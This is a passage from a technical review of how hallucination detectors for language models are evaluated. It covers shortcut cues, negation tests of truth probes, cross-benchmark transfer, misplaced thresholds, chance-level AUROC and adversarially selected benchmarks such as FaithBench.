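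The labels of constructed errors are sometimes wrong. A model asked to write a false answer may write a true one, and the supposedly correct texts may contain errors that nobody planted. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an audit that searches machine-written "hallucinations" for exact copies of the true text and for conversational filler. A program can find exact copies by comparing each altered text with its original, but finding a paraphrase that is still true requires checking its meaning, as HalluPeer does.

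HaluEval also includes 5,000 natural ChatGPT responses labeled by people, 19.5 percent of which contain errors. ChatGPT as a judge was 79.4 percent accurate on these responses and 62.6 percent accurate on the constructed answers to questions. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 80.5 percent accurate on the natural responses and about 50 percent accurate on the constructed answers, so the judge's higher accuracy on the natural responses doesn't mean that natural errors were easier to find.

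### Scores within groups and trivial baselines

The most direct test for a suspected shortcut is to hold it constant. If a detector only recognizes the task, its AUROC within each task will be 0.5. The same method works for generators, subject areas and answer length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four equal groups by length and reports the AUROC and base rate of each. The base rate ranges from 45 to 70 percent, so length is related to errors. But the paper's detector has an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length can't account for most of its success. Smaller groups give less precise results. The longest tenth contains only 31 answers, and the AUROC there is 0.865 ± 0.08.

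Researchers can estimate how much a shortcut could contribute by training a simple classifier on cues such as task, generator, length and whether the answer is a refusal, and reporting its score beside the detector's as a trivial baseline. If the two scores are close, researchers need to test the detector within groups of answers that share these cues before claiming that it works. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend such baselines, along with comparisons to simple probes and tests on a dataset not used for training or tuning. They also suggest having the detector mark the incorrect part of the answer, which it couldn't do if it only recognized the task.

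Both methods are limited to cues that someone has thought of.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question from the same source. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the detector rates the wrong answer as more suspicious. Features of the question, task or source can't raise the score, because they are the same for both answers.

Differences between the answers can still reveal which one is wrong. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 such pairs about financial documents. The wrong answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. The shortest wrong answer has 28 words, while at least half the correct ones have 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the errors and have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75. The presence of a number is a weak cue, since 71.1 percent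 of the wrong answers and 66.9 percent of the correct ones contain one.

Better pairs consist of a correct and an incorrect answer that differ only in the error, as when someone replaces one number in a correct answer. If only the incorrect answer has been edited, the detector may still be responding to signs of editing. Rewording the correct answer by the same method, without changing its meaning, would remove that difference.

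### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but leaves its subject and most of its wording unchanged. Levinstein and Herrmann used negation to test probes modeled on SAPLMA. Using Llama 30B, they trained the probes on simple true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on a topic left out of the training, first with the original statements and then with negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives the range of accuracy over three of the model's layers. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.5.

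| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

The further training included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic, yet accuracy on the negated test statements stayed far below accuracy on ordinary statements. The probes had learned something that coincides with truth in ordinary statements but not in negated ones. They didn't simply ignore the word "not," since that would have given an accuracy of about 0.18 on scientific facts.

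Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on a model's activations, without labels, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The probes met this condition well, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. In the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. They had mostly learned to recognize negation, which shows that a probe can be logically consistent without tracking truth.

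Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that more negated examples in training would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that many other properties coincide with truth in any set of statements that people can label with confidence. A probe might respond to whether a statement is commonly believed, for instance, or appears in textbooks. Researchers could separate these properties from truth by adding true statements that few people believe and false ones that many do, but they can't do this for questions nobody can answer yet.

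## Does a detector that works on one benchmark work on others?

Detectors fitted to one benchmark often lose most of their skill on another, though some keep it. Results are especially mixed for probes, with one study finding AUROCs near 0.5 on new data and another finding an average of 0.85. The two studies used very different benchmarks, so part of the disagreement may come from how similar the benchmarks within each study were.

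### What the detector may use before the test

In a cross-benchmark test, researchers build the detector on a source benchmark and score it on a target benchmark. In the strict version, they set every adjustable part using only the source, including the training examples, the layer that a probe reads, the wording of a judge's prompt, the threshold, and whether a high score means an error or a correct answer. A researcher who tried all 32 layers of a model and reported the one that did best on the target would be using the target's labels, even if the probe never trained on them.

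Researchers with several benchmarks can train a detector on each one and test every detector on all of them. Four benchmarks give 16 scores, of which four come from training and testing on the same benchmark and 12 measure transfer to a different one. The fairest comparison is between detectors tested on the same benchmark, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and base rate. Researchers can also run a leave-one-benchmark-out test, which trains a detector on all the benchmarks but one and tests it on the one left out. This measures how well a detector trained on varied data performs on a new benchmark.

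Different benchmarks can share material. HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, so training a detector on one and testing it on the other may reuse the same questions. An LLM judge's training data may also have included a public benchmark.

### A ranking can transfer when the threshold does not

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 on its source benchmark, with normally distributed scores as in the earlier example. The answers on a new benchmark are longer, and this raises every score, for wrong and correct answers alike, by one standard deviation. On a third benchmark every score is one standard deviation lower. Each benchmark has 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the threshold stays where it was:

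| | Source benchmark | Scores higher | Scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 193 | 87 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 311 | 9 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Precision | 67% | 38% | 91% |

AUROC doesn't change, because moving all the scores by the same amount keeps them in the same order. Precision falls from 67 to 38 percent on the benchmark with higher scores, although the base rate is the same. If only 5 percent of the answers there were wrong, precision would be about 12 percent.

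An operator can fix this kind of failure with a modest number of labels. With 200 correct answers from the new setting, they could set the threshold so that the detector flags 10 percent of them, and the true false alarm rate would probably be within about four points of 10 percent. A transfer test should report AUROC together with recall and the false alarm rate at the source's threshold, so that readers can tell a misplaced threshold from a poor ranking. If researchers used target labels to reset the threshold, they should report those results separately.

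### How benchmarks differ

Belikova and Rykov express the dependence on the benchmark in a formula. The score of a detector d on a benchmark B is

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)], where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E))

Here x is the input, y is the generator's output, E is the available evidence and ℓ is the benchmark's label. The function Π converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold. The scoring rule is μ, and E[…] is the average over the benchmark's items. Of these terms, only d depends solely on the detector.

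Belikova and Rykov describe the differences between benchmarks along three axes:

- **Granularity** is the unit that carries a label, such as a whole response, a claim or a span of text.
- **Provenance** is how the errors came about. Besides natural and constructed errors, there are "semi-natural" ones, which models make under conditions chosen to cause them. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the text that a model needs to answer its questions.
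- **Typology** is the set of distinctions that the labels make. HaluEval has only two labels, while RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from unsupported additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones.

How to interpret a drop in a detector's score on a new benchmark depends on what changed between the two benchmarks. If the original benchmark counts true but unsupported statements as errors and the new one doesn't, a detector that has learned the original definition perfectly will wrongly flag such statements on the new one. The most informative tests change one thing at a time, but most published tests change several at once.

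### One method on many datasets

Researchers began to score detectors on collections of datasets before chatbots became common. In 2022, Laban and colleagues combined six datasets of summaries into a benchmark called SummaC. They measured balanced accuracy and chose a separate threshold for each dataset using its validation data. That same year, Honovich and colleagues published TRUE, which used AUROC on 11 datasets and so needed no threshold. LLM-AggreFact, published in 2024, is a collection of claims that detectors check against documents. Its main results use balanced accuracy with no threshold tuning for individual datasets, the strictest threshold rule of the three.

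OpenHalDet covers a wider range of tasks, with 17 datasets in eight scenarios. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on output from four main generators, two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC range in each scenario across all detectors and these four generators. It also gives separate ranges for SAPLMA and for MIND, a probe trained without human labels.

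| Scenario | All detectors | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.54–0.82 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.51–0.84 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Summaries | 0.50–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.51–0.84 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.74–0.84 |
| Science | 0.50–0.81 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Code | 0.51–0.77 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Tool use | 0.50–0.93 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.88–0.92 |
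| Multilingual questions | 0.50–0.80 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.72–0.75 |

SAPLMA and MIND stay furthest above chance in their worst results. Across the 32 combinations of scenario and generator, their AUROCs average 0.74 and 0.75, with lows of 0.57 and 0.54. Every other detector falls below 0.53 on at least one combination. Perplexity, which needs no training, averages 0.67.

The best detector varies with the task. On answers by Llama-3.2-3B, each of five detectors scores highest in at least one of the eight scenarios. An entropy measure called SAR is best on multilingual questions, with an AUROC of 0.80, but scores only 0.54 on summaries. The version of SelfCheckGPT based on natural language inference is best on summaries, at 0.70, but scores 0.56 on science.

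These results mostly show how well a method works when researchers fit it separately to each task. Li and colleagues divided every dataset into training, validation and test parts, so SAPLMA apparently had labeled examples from each dataset before it was tested. The SAPLMA column is encouraging for a developer who has labels for a new task, but it is closer to an upper limit for someone who wants to use an already trained probe on one.

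The lowest values may also be too high. About 50 of the more than 500 AUROCs lie between 0.50 and 0.53, but none lies below 0.50. As with the results of Janiak and colleagues, this may mean that the direction of each score was chosen to fit the labels, which is not allowed in a strict transfer test.

### Probes that failed on new data

Dubanowska and colleagues moved already fitted detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They kept the layers and settings that had worked best on RAGTruth. The table shows AUROC with Llama 2 7B as the generator:

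| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |

SAPLMA's ranking and threshold both failed in transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the threshold flagged almost every answer. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was also close to random.

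The table overstates how much skill the detectors lost, because a detector can get much of a high overall score on RAGTruth by recognizing which task a response comes from. But even the lesser skill the linear probes showed within single tasks did not transfer to SQuAD. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors only on RAGTruth's question answering, the task most like SQuAD, AUROC on SQuAD was between 0.49 and 0.51.

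They also moved detectors between the three tasks within RAGTruth, which share annotators and labeling rules. Of the 24 resulting AUROCs, 19 were below 0.55, and the highest was 0.65. The linear probe had little skill to transfer in this experiment. Because its settings were chosen for all tasks together, it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on.

Users tune ReDeEP's settings on each dataset, and these settings can also fail to transfer. On Dolly, with Llama 3 8B as the generator, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. F1 fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, because the threshold was so low that ReDeEP flagged most answers in both cases. The published scores are consistent with a test set containing 38 errors, of which ReDeEP found 33 with either group of settings, while its false alarms rose from 42 to 51. With so few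 errors, both AUROCs are imprecise.

### A case where F1 hides what happened

*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, a master's thesis by Preiß (2025), reports results for every pairing of training and test benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B read a question with a proposed answer and judged whether the answer was true. A probe then used the model's activations to predict whether that judgment was wrong. The three benchmarks were HaluEval; TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; and ReFact, which contains human answers to science questions, both in their original form and with altered facts.

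Preiß trained each probe ten times. The version that compares the model's layers with one another averaged an F1 of 0.72 on the benchmark used for training and 0.44 on the others. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.53 on the training benchmark and 0.58 on the others, so the probe did worse than this baseline on new benchmarks.

As with ReaLMistake, a low F1 alone does not prove that the probe had no skill. Preiß also reports how much the model's accuracy would change if users reversed every judgment that the probe flagged. Each correct flag repairs a mistake and each false alarm creates one, so the change in accuracy equals the share of true positives minus the share of false positives. Let Δ be that change and π the base rate. The share of true positives is then

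TP / N = F1 × (π − Δ) / (2 × (1 − F1))

This makes it possible to estimate recall, the false alarm rate and balanced accuracy:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1, flag everything | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| HaluEval | TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| HaluEval | ReFact | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
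| TruthfulQA | HaluEval | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | ReFact | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The probes detected errors better than chance on their own benchmarks, but barely so on the others. A misplaced threshold probably doesn't explain the drop, because the probes flagged between a third and three fifths of the items on the new benchmarks. At that rate, probes that ranked items well by likelihood of error would have clearly beaten chance. However, the figures are averages over ten runs, and would look similar if some runs flagged nearly everything and others nearly nothing.

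Training on ReFact gave the highest F1 scores on new benchmarks, with 0.50 on HaluEval and 0.54 on TruthfulQA. These scores come from only one of ten runs, because Preiß left out the nine that had an F1 of zero on the validation data. The remaining run's scores on all three benchmarks, including 0.65 on ReFact itself, match those of flagging everything, so the probe seems to have learned nothing.

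Preiß also tried training on two benchmarks in succession. For the other version of the probe, which doesn't compare layers, this raised average F1 from 0.43 to 0.47 on benchmarks other than the last one used for training. But using the probe still lowered the model's accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points, so F1 probably rose because the probe flagged more often, not more accurately.

### A new generator on the same benchmark

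Probes do better when only the generator changes. Many detectors are meant to run on one model's activations while checking another model's text, which would make probes usable on closed models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this on RAGTruth, where a single detector had an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.934 on each of the benchmark's six generators. Leaving one generator out of the training data, with the amount of data held equal, changed the average AUROC by less than 0.005. The largest drop for a single generator was 0.012.

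Part of this success may again come from recognizing RAGTruth's three tasks, which a probe can do for an unfamiliar generator as well.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests probes that look for invented names, dates and other entities. The AUROC of a probe on Mistral-Small-24B differed by at most 0.02 depending on whether it was trained on text by that model or by Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on larger models were also better than those on smaller models at checking text by other models. Changing the model that writes the text therefore seems to hurt these probes less than changing the benchmark, at least when the models make similar kinds of mistakes.

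### Probes that worked on new benchmarks

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer with a probe that uses very little information from the generator. The probe relies on the "logit lens", which converts a network's intermediate state into probabilities for the next token, as if the network stopped there. TriLens applies the lens at three points in every layer and records only the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread. For the models tested, this gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer, about a thirtieth of what SAPLMA uses.

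Yang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on every pairing of HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The table compares the mean AUROC of the 12 transfer tests with the mean for detectors trained and tested on the same benchmark, over three generators:

| Detector | Same benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| ICR Probe | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.68 |

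TriLens had the highest AUROC in all 12 transfer tests. Its small number of inputs may help, since entropies contain less information about a question's topic or format than full activations do. But all three detectors kept most of their performance, including SAPLMA, which had failed when transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

The benchmarks in this experiment resemble one another much more than RAGTruth resembles SQuAD. All four contain English questions, half the items in each are wrong, and HaluEval and HotpotQA draw on the same questions. For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues used right and wrong answers supplied with the datasets, so the probe read the activations of a model processing text it had not written. If the supplied wrong answers share some feature, a detector could rely on it across benchmarks. Yang and colleagues don't take the result as evidence of universal generalization.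 A test on long summaries or natural errors would be more informative.

A single TriLens probe trained on all four benchmarks scored only about 1.4 points lower, on average, than separate probes for each. This suggests that an operator with several known tasks may not need a separate detector for each. It doesn't show transfer to new benchmarks, because the training data included examples from every benchmark tested.

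Leave-one-benchmark-out results give some support to training on varied data. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), SAPLMA trained on three datasets and faced a fourth, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. The paper's own method, LaaB, adds the model's judgment of its own answer and trains the detector to make the two kinds of evidence agree. The scores are macro-F1, for which chance is at most 0.50:

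| Dataset left out of training | SAPLMA | SAPLMA with LaaB |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| NQ-Open | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| HaluEval | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.59 |

SAPLMA beat chance on every dataset. It did best on TriviaQA, where its training data included NQ-Open, another collection of short factual questions. It did worst on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unlike the other three. The experiment doesn't include probes trained on a single dataset, so it can't show how much of the success came from training on varied datasets and how much from including a similar one.

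### Judges on several benchmarks

An LLM judge doesn't need to be fitted to a benchmark, so its accuracy should suffer less when the benchmark changes. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with five other groups of hallucination measures. The study covers four datasets and 37 generators, but it compares the measures with human labels on only two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, using the responses supplied with them. The 37 generators answered questions from the other two datasets, where the study examines how the measures' scores vary with model size and other factors.

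The table compares the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue. The scores are weighted F1, for which Kulkarni and colleagues report a chance level of 0.50 to 0.56.

| Data | GPT-4o-mini | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG conversations | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Begin, Topical-Chat conversations | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia conversations | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| HaluEval, conversations | 0.74 | 0.49 |
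| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Critic matched the judge on Begin but fell to about chance on HaluEval. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute its success on Begin to its training on dialogue, but it failed on HaluEval's conversations too. How the errors were produced may matter more. Older models made the errors in Begin without being told to, whereas ChatGPT was instructed to write the ones in HaluEval. The judge stayed above chance on all five sets, though only modestly on HaluEval's questions.

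Some of the other measures only appeared to transfer. A consistency model from a collection called UniEval had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.65 on two of the Begin sets. At the threshold that gave the best weighted F1, however, it labeled every response a hallucination, and Kulkarni and colleagues call such success a "mirage." The 0.65 may also be no better than chance, because chance for this score is the base rate, not the 0.50 that Kulkarni and colleagues give, and most responses in those two sets are hallucinations.

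Kulkarni and colleagues did not strictly test the judge's transfer either, because they changed its prompt for each benchmark. For Begin, the judge chose among five descriptions of how a response related to the source, and the researchers counted a response that added information as a hallucination even if it was otherwise consistent. For HaluEval, they used the benchmark's own prompts. Adapting the prompt is reasonable when benchmarks define errors differently, and an operator can do it without labels. But the result is for a judge with a suitable prompt for each task, and a single prompt might do worse.

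Chen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Mistral model had a higher AUROC than the basic judge on every benchmark where they tested both, but they trained the Mistral model separately for each benchmark. A developer with enough labels from the intended setting may therefore do better with a trained detector, while the judge is the safer choice when no such labels exist.

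## When does a score near chance show that a detector does not work?

Several detectors in the previous section had AUROCs near 0.5 on a new benchmark. This may mean that they can't tell wrong answers from correct ones. But a detector with skill can also score near chance if the benchmark contains few errors, if its designers kept only the hardest items, or if the threshold or the direction of the scores is wrong. Conversely, the best of many attempts without skill will usually score above chance.

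### Too few errors

The AUROC of a detector without skill varies around 0.5 by luck. With m errors and n correct items, and no ties among the scores, its standard error is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

About 95 percent of no-skill results fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5:

| Errors | Correct items | 95% range of AUROC without skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.32–0.68 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.37–0.63 |
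| 50 | 50 | 0.39–0.61 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.46–0.54 |

The size of the smaller group largely determines the width of the range. With 20 errors, the range cannot be narrower than about 0.37 to 0.63, however many correct answers there are. A benchmark of 1,000 answers with 20 errors therefore gives a less precise AUROC than one of 100 answers with 50 errors.

A permutation test can check whether any score, including F1 and average precision, is better than chance. The researcher keeps the detector's output, shuffles the labels at random, recalculates the score, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the one from the real labels. For the six-answer list in the first section, there are only 20 ways to mark three answers as wrong, so we can check them all. Four of them give an AUROC of at least 7/9, or 0.78, which is the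 detector's score. The p-value is therefore 0.20, and the score is little evidence of skill. Even a perfect ranking of those six answers would have a p-value of 0.05.

The shuffling has to preserve any pattern in the labels that shouldn't count as skill at detecting errors. If a benchmark pools tasks with different error rates, the researcher should shuffle labels only within each task, or a detector could pass the test just by recognizing which task an answer came from. If the detector was trained on the same labels, the researcher has to retrain it after every shuffle.

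### No evidence of skill is not evidence of no skill

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.55 on 50 errors and 50 correct answers. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.66, so the detector could have no skill or be modestly useful. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would score within the range expected from a detector with no skill in about 60 percent of tests this size. Such a result is best described as "not distinguishable from chance", which reflects the small size of the test as much as the detector's skill.

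To show that a detector is at chance, a researcher first has to decide how much skill would be too little to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the 90 percent interval lies entirely within that margin. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of language skills, used this test to find out whether a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output affects its scores. Their margin was 5 points on a 100-point scale:

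| Model and task | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, grammar | −2.3 to +2.1 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, grammar | −6.5 to −0.2 | no |
| Grok 4.3, translation | −4.6 to −2.0 | yes |

The interval for Grok 4.3 excludes zero, so the setting probably does affect its translations, but by less than the margin.

The same test for a detector could use a margin of 0.45 to 0.55 on AUROC. Even if the observed AUROC were exactly 0.50, the confidence interval would fit inside that margin only with at least about 180 errors and 180 correct answers. The researcher would need about 570 of each for the interval to fit 80 percent of the time when the detector truly has no skill.

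### Keeping the items on which detectors disagree

When two yes-or-no detectors disagree about an item, exactly one of them is right. If a benchmark contains only such items, the mean accuracy of those two detectors is 50 percent, however good they are. Suppose one detector is right on 95 percent of 1,000 items and another on 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 230 items:

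| | All 1,000 items | 230 disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Better detector | 95% | 83% |
| Weaker detector | 80% | 17% |
| Mean | 87.5% | 50% |

The better detector still scores higher, but the scores no longer show how accurate either detector is overall. The same is true of balanced accuracy, because the argument applies separately to the errors and to the correct items. It doesn't apply to a third detector that wasn't used to select the items. If that detector is right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent of the other two's, it will also be right on 90 percent of the disputed items. A low score for a third detector therefore means that it has trouble with the same items as the two used for selection.

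Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, selected summaries on which detectors disagreed, so that experts wouldn't spend time on obvious cases. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models: True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries, and after further cleaning they had 750 summaries of 75 passages. The highest balanced accuracy of any detector was 62.3 percent, and most were near 50, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that there is much room for improvement.

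This selection rule doesn't force the mean to 50 percent. With five detectors, between one and four are right about a disputed summary, so their mean accuracy on it can range from 20 to 80 percent. Up to three summaries per passage may also be undisputed. But the rule removes most of the cases that the five detectors handle easily. In the results that Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) published for the first version of the benchmark, the five detectors' balanced accuracies average 51.5 percent.

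The 2025 results also show how differently detectors can arrive at a score near chance. Under the scoring rule, 501 summaries contain an error and 249 don't. Together with the published balanced accuracy and macro-F1, these totals imply how many summaries each detector flagged:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Errors flagged, of 501 | Correct summaries flagged, of 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-NLI | 51.0% | about 18 | about 4 |
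| GPT-4o as a judge | 56.2% | about 80 | about 9 |
| RAGAS, using GPT-4o | 62.3% | about 236 | about 56 |

GPT-4o missed most of the errors, but about 90 percent of the 89 summaries it flagged did contain one. On this benchmark, 67 percent of summaries contain an error, so 89 summaries picked at random would include about 59 with errors, give or take 8. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is low because it flagged so few summaries, but it clearly has skill even on this material. True-NLI flagged only about 22 summaries, too few to tell whether it has any skill.

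Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested many of the same detectors on FaithBench and on three collections of summaries chosen without regard to disagreement. The table gives balanced accuracy when each detector judged whole summaries:

| Detector | Helped select FaithBench? | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
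| GPT-4o | yes | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| TrueTeacher | yes | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | no | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |

GPT-4o is a much better detector than the last column alone suggests. Scores also fell sharply for the two detectors that were not used to select the summaries, so the summaries are hard for detectors in general, not only for the five used to select them. GPT-4o's score is about six points higher here than in the original study, probably in part because Tamber and colleagues dropped summaries with ambiguous labels.

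Unreliable labels could also push every detector's score toward chance, but they aren't the main explanation here. When Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini the experts' annotations of the nine other summaries of the same article, its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0 percent, which wouldn't have happened if the labels were mostly noise. This score isn't comparable with scores obtained without the annotations, because models often make the same mistake about the same article, and o3-mini could read about that mistake in the annotations.

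FaithBench can therefore show whether a new detector correctly classifies summaries on which older detectors disagree, but it can't measure accuracy on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for challenging summaries.

### Keeping the items that models get wrong

Benchmark designers can go further and keep the items that existing models get wrong, which can push scores below chance. The grammar part of M-GATE tests whether models can tell if a sentence contains a mistake. It has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, and half of them contain an error. Professional linguists wrote the sentences while an app showed them how five models responded, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of the five misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then chose the hardest of the sentences that other linguists approved. At most three of the five models were right about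 any qualifying sentence, so the group's mean accuracy on these sentences can't exceed 60 percent.

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models. Even with each model in its best configuration, the median Matthews correlation was −0.02, and the highest was 0.36. The 3,000 sentences are enough to distinguish skill from chance, because the correlation of a model without skill would nearly always be within 0.04 of zero. The lowest score, −0.34 for Qwen 3-235B, therefore can't be due to chance, and it is worse than guessing would have produced. Qwen 3-235B wasn't one of the five models used for selection, but it apparently makes many of the same mistakes as they do.

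Burkert and colleagues attribute the low scores to the deliberate difficulty of the sentences, and they ran two checks. First, they grouped the benchmark's sentences by how many of the five models each had fooled. The median correlation was 0.19 for sentences that fooled two models, 0.00 for three, and −0.35 for four or five. Second, they tested five configurations on 541 approved sentences that hadn't made it into the benchmark. Four of the results are shown here:

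| Model | Correlation on the benchmark | Correlation on the unused sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 |

This shows clearly that the models can detect grammatical errors. But the second column overstates their ability on ordinary text, because Burkert and colleagues used only sentences that had fooled at most one of the five models. That selects for easy sentences, although they describe the set as free of adversarial selection. A random sample of all the approved sentences, or of mistakes from real documents, would give a fairer estimate.

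Selection also lowers some models' scores more than others'. When Burkert and colleagues rescored the models on sentences that qualified without the vote of Meta's model, the correlation of Meta's models rose by 0.11 more than that of the other models. Two xAI models gained about 0.07 in the same way, although only an older related model, not these two, had been used in the selection. The effect was negligible for Google's and OpenAI's models.

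### A misplaced threshold

A misplaced threshold can bring a good detector's balanced accuracy down to near chance. For example, if the detector with an AUROC of 0.93 in the comparison of three benchmarks had a threshold so high that it flagged only one correct answer in 10,000, it would catch about 5 percent of the errors and have a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Researchers can usually spot this problem from the number of flags, as with GPT-4o and True-NLI on FaithBench. If the detector gives a score or a probability, AUROC shows whether a lower threshold could help. If a judge answers only yes or no, researchers can ask it for a probability instead.

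### Scores that run the wrong way

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a detector tends to give correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so a detector that is reliably backward is still useful, though that reliability is hard to establish.

In HalluScan, Cherif reports that three of six methods tended to rate small models' correct answers as more likely to be wrong than their incorrect ones. The three were semantic entropy, an LLM judge, and a method that checks claims against retrieved documents. Cherif suggests that this happened with semantic entropy because small models repeat the same misconception when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in varied ways. Cherif reversed the scores of all three methods for the rest of the study.

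The pooled results give little reason to think that any of the three was really backward. About 339 of the 600 responses were wrong, so the AUROC of a detector without skill would usually lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Undoing the reversal gives the original values:

| Method | AUROC as designed | AUROC after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| LLM judge | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and verification | 0.546 | 0.454 |

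All three original values are within the range expected by chance. The retrieval method's value was above 0.5, and the reversal made its pooled score worse.

Cherif argues that the reversal uncovered skill in single domains. On commonsense questions, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.30 to 0.70. But that domain has only 5 wrong answers among 200, so AUROCs for a detector with no skill range from about 0.24 to 0.76. On science questions, the reversed scores had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original direction worked slightly better. The clearest sign of a real reversal is the retrieval method's original AUROC of 0.39 on open-domain questions, just below the chance range of 0.41 to 0.59. One such value is weak evidence when three methods were tested in three domains.

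Reversing a score after seeing the labels is unfair because it gives the detector two chances to score above 0.5. A detector without skill is as likely to score below 0.5 as above it. If researchers reverse every result below 0.5, the values they report for such a detector will never be below 0.5 and will average 0.5 plus 0.8 standard errors. That average is about 0.55 with 50 errors and 50 correct answers, and about 0.60 with the 5 errors and 195 correct answers on the commonsense questions.

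The fair fix is to choose the detector's direction on one set of labeled answers and measure its AUROC on another. Cherif advises checking the direction on labeled validation data before using these methods. This doesn't take many labels if the detector has useful skill. With 50 errors and 50 correct answers, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.40 would measure below 0.5 about 96 percent of the time. If the direction is still unclear after such a check, the detector probably has too little skill to be worth reversing.

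### The best of many attempts

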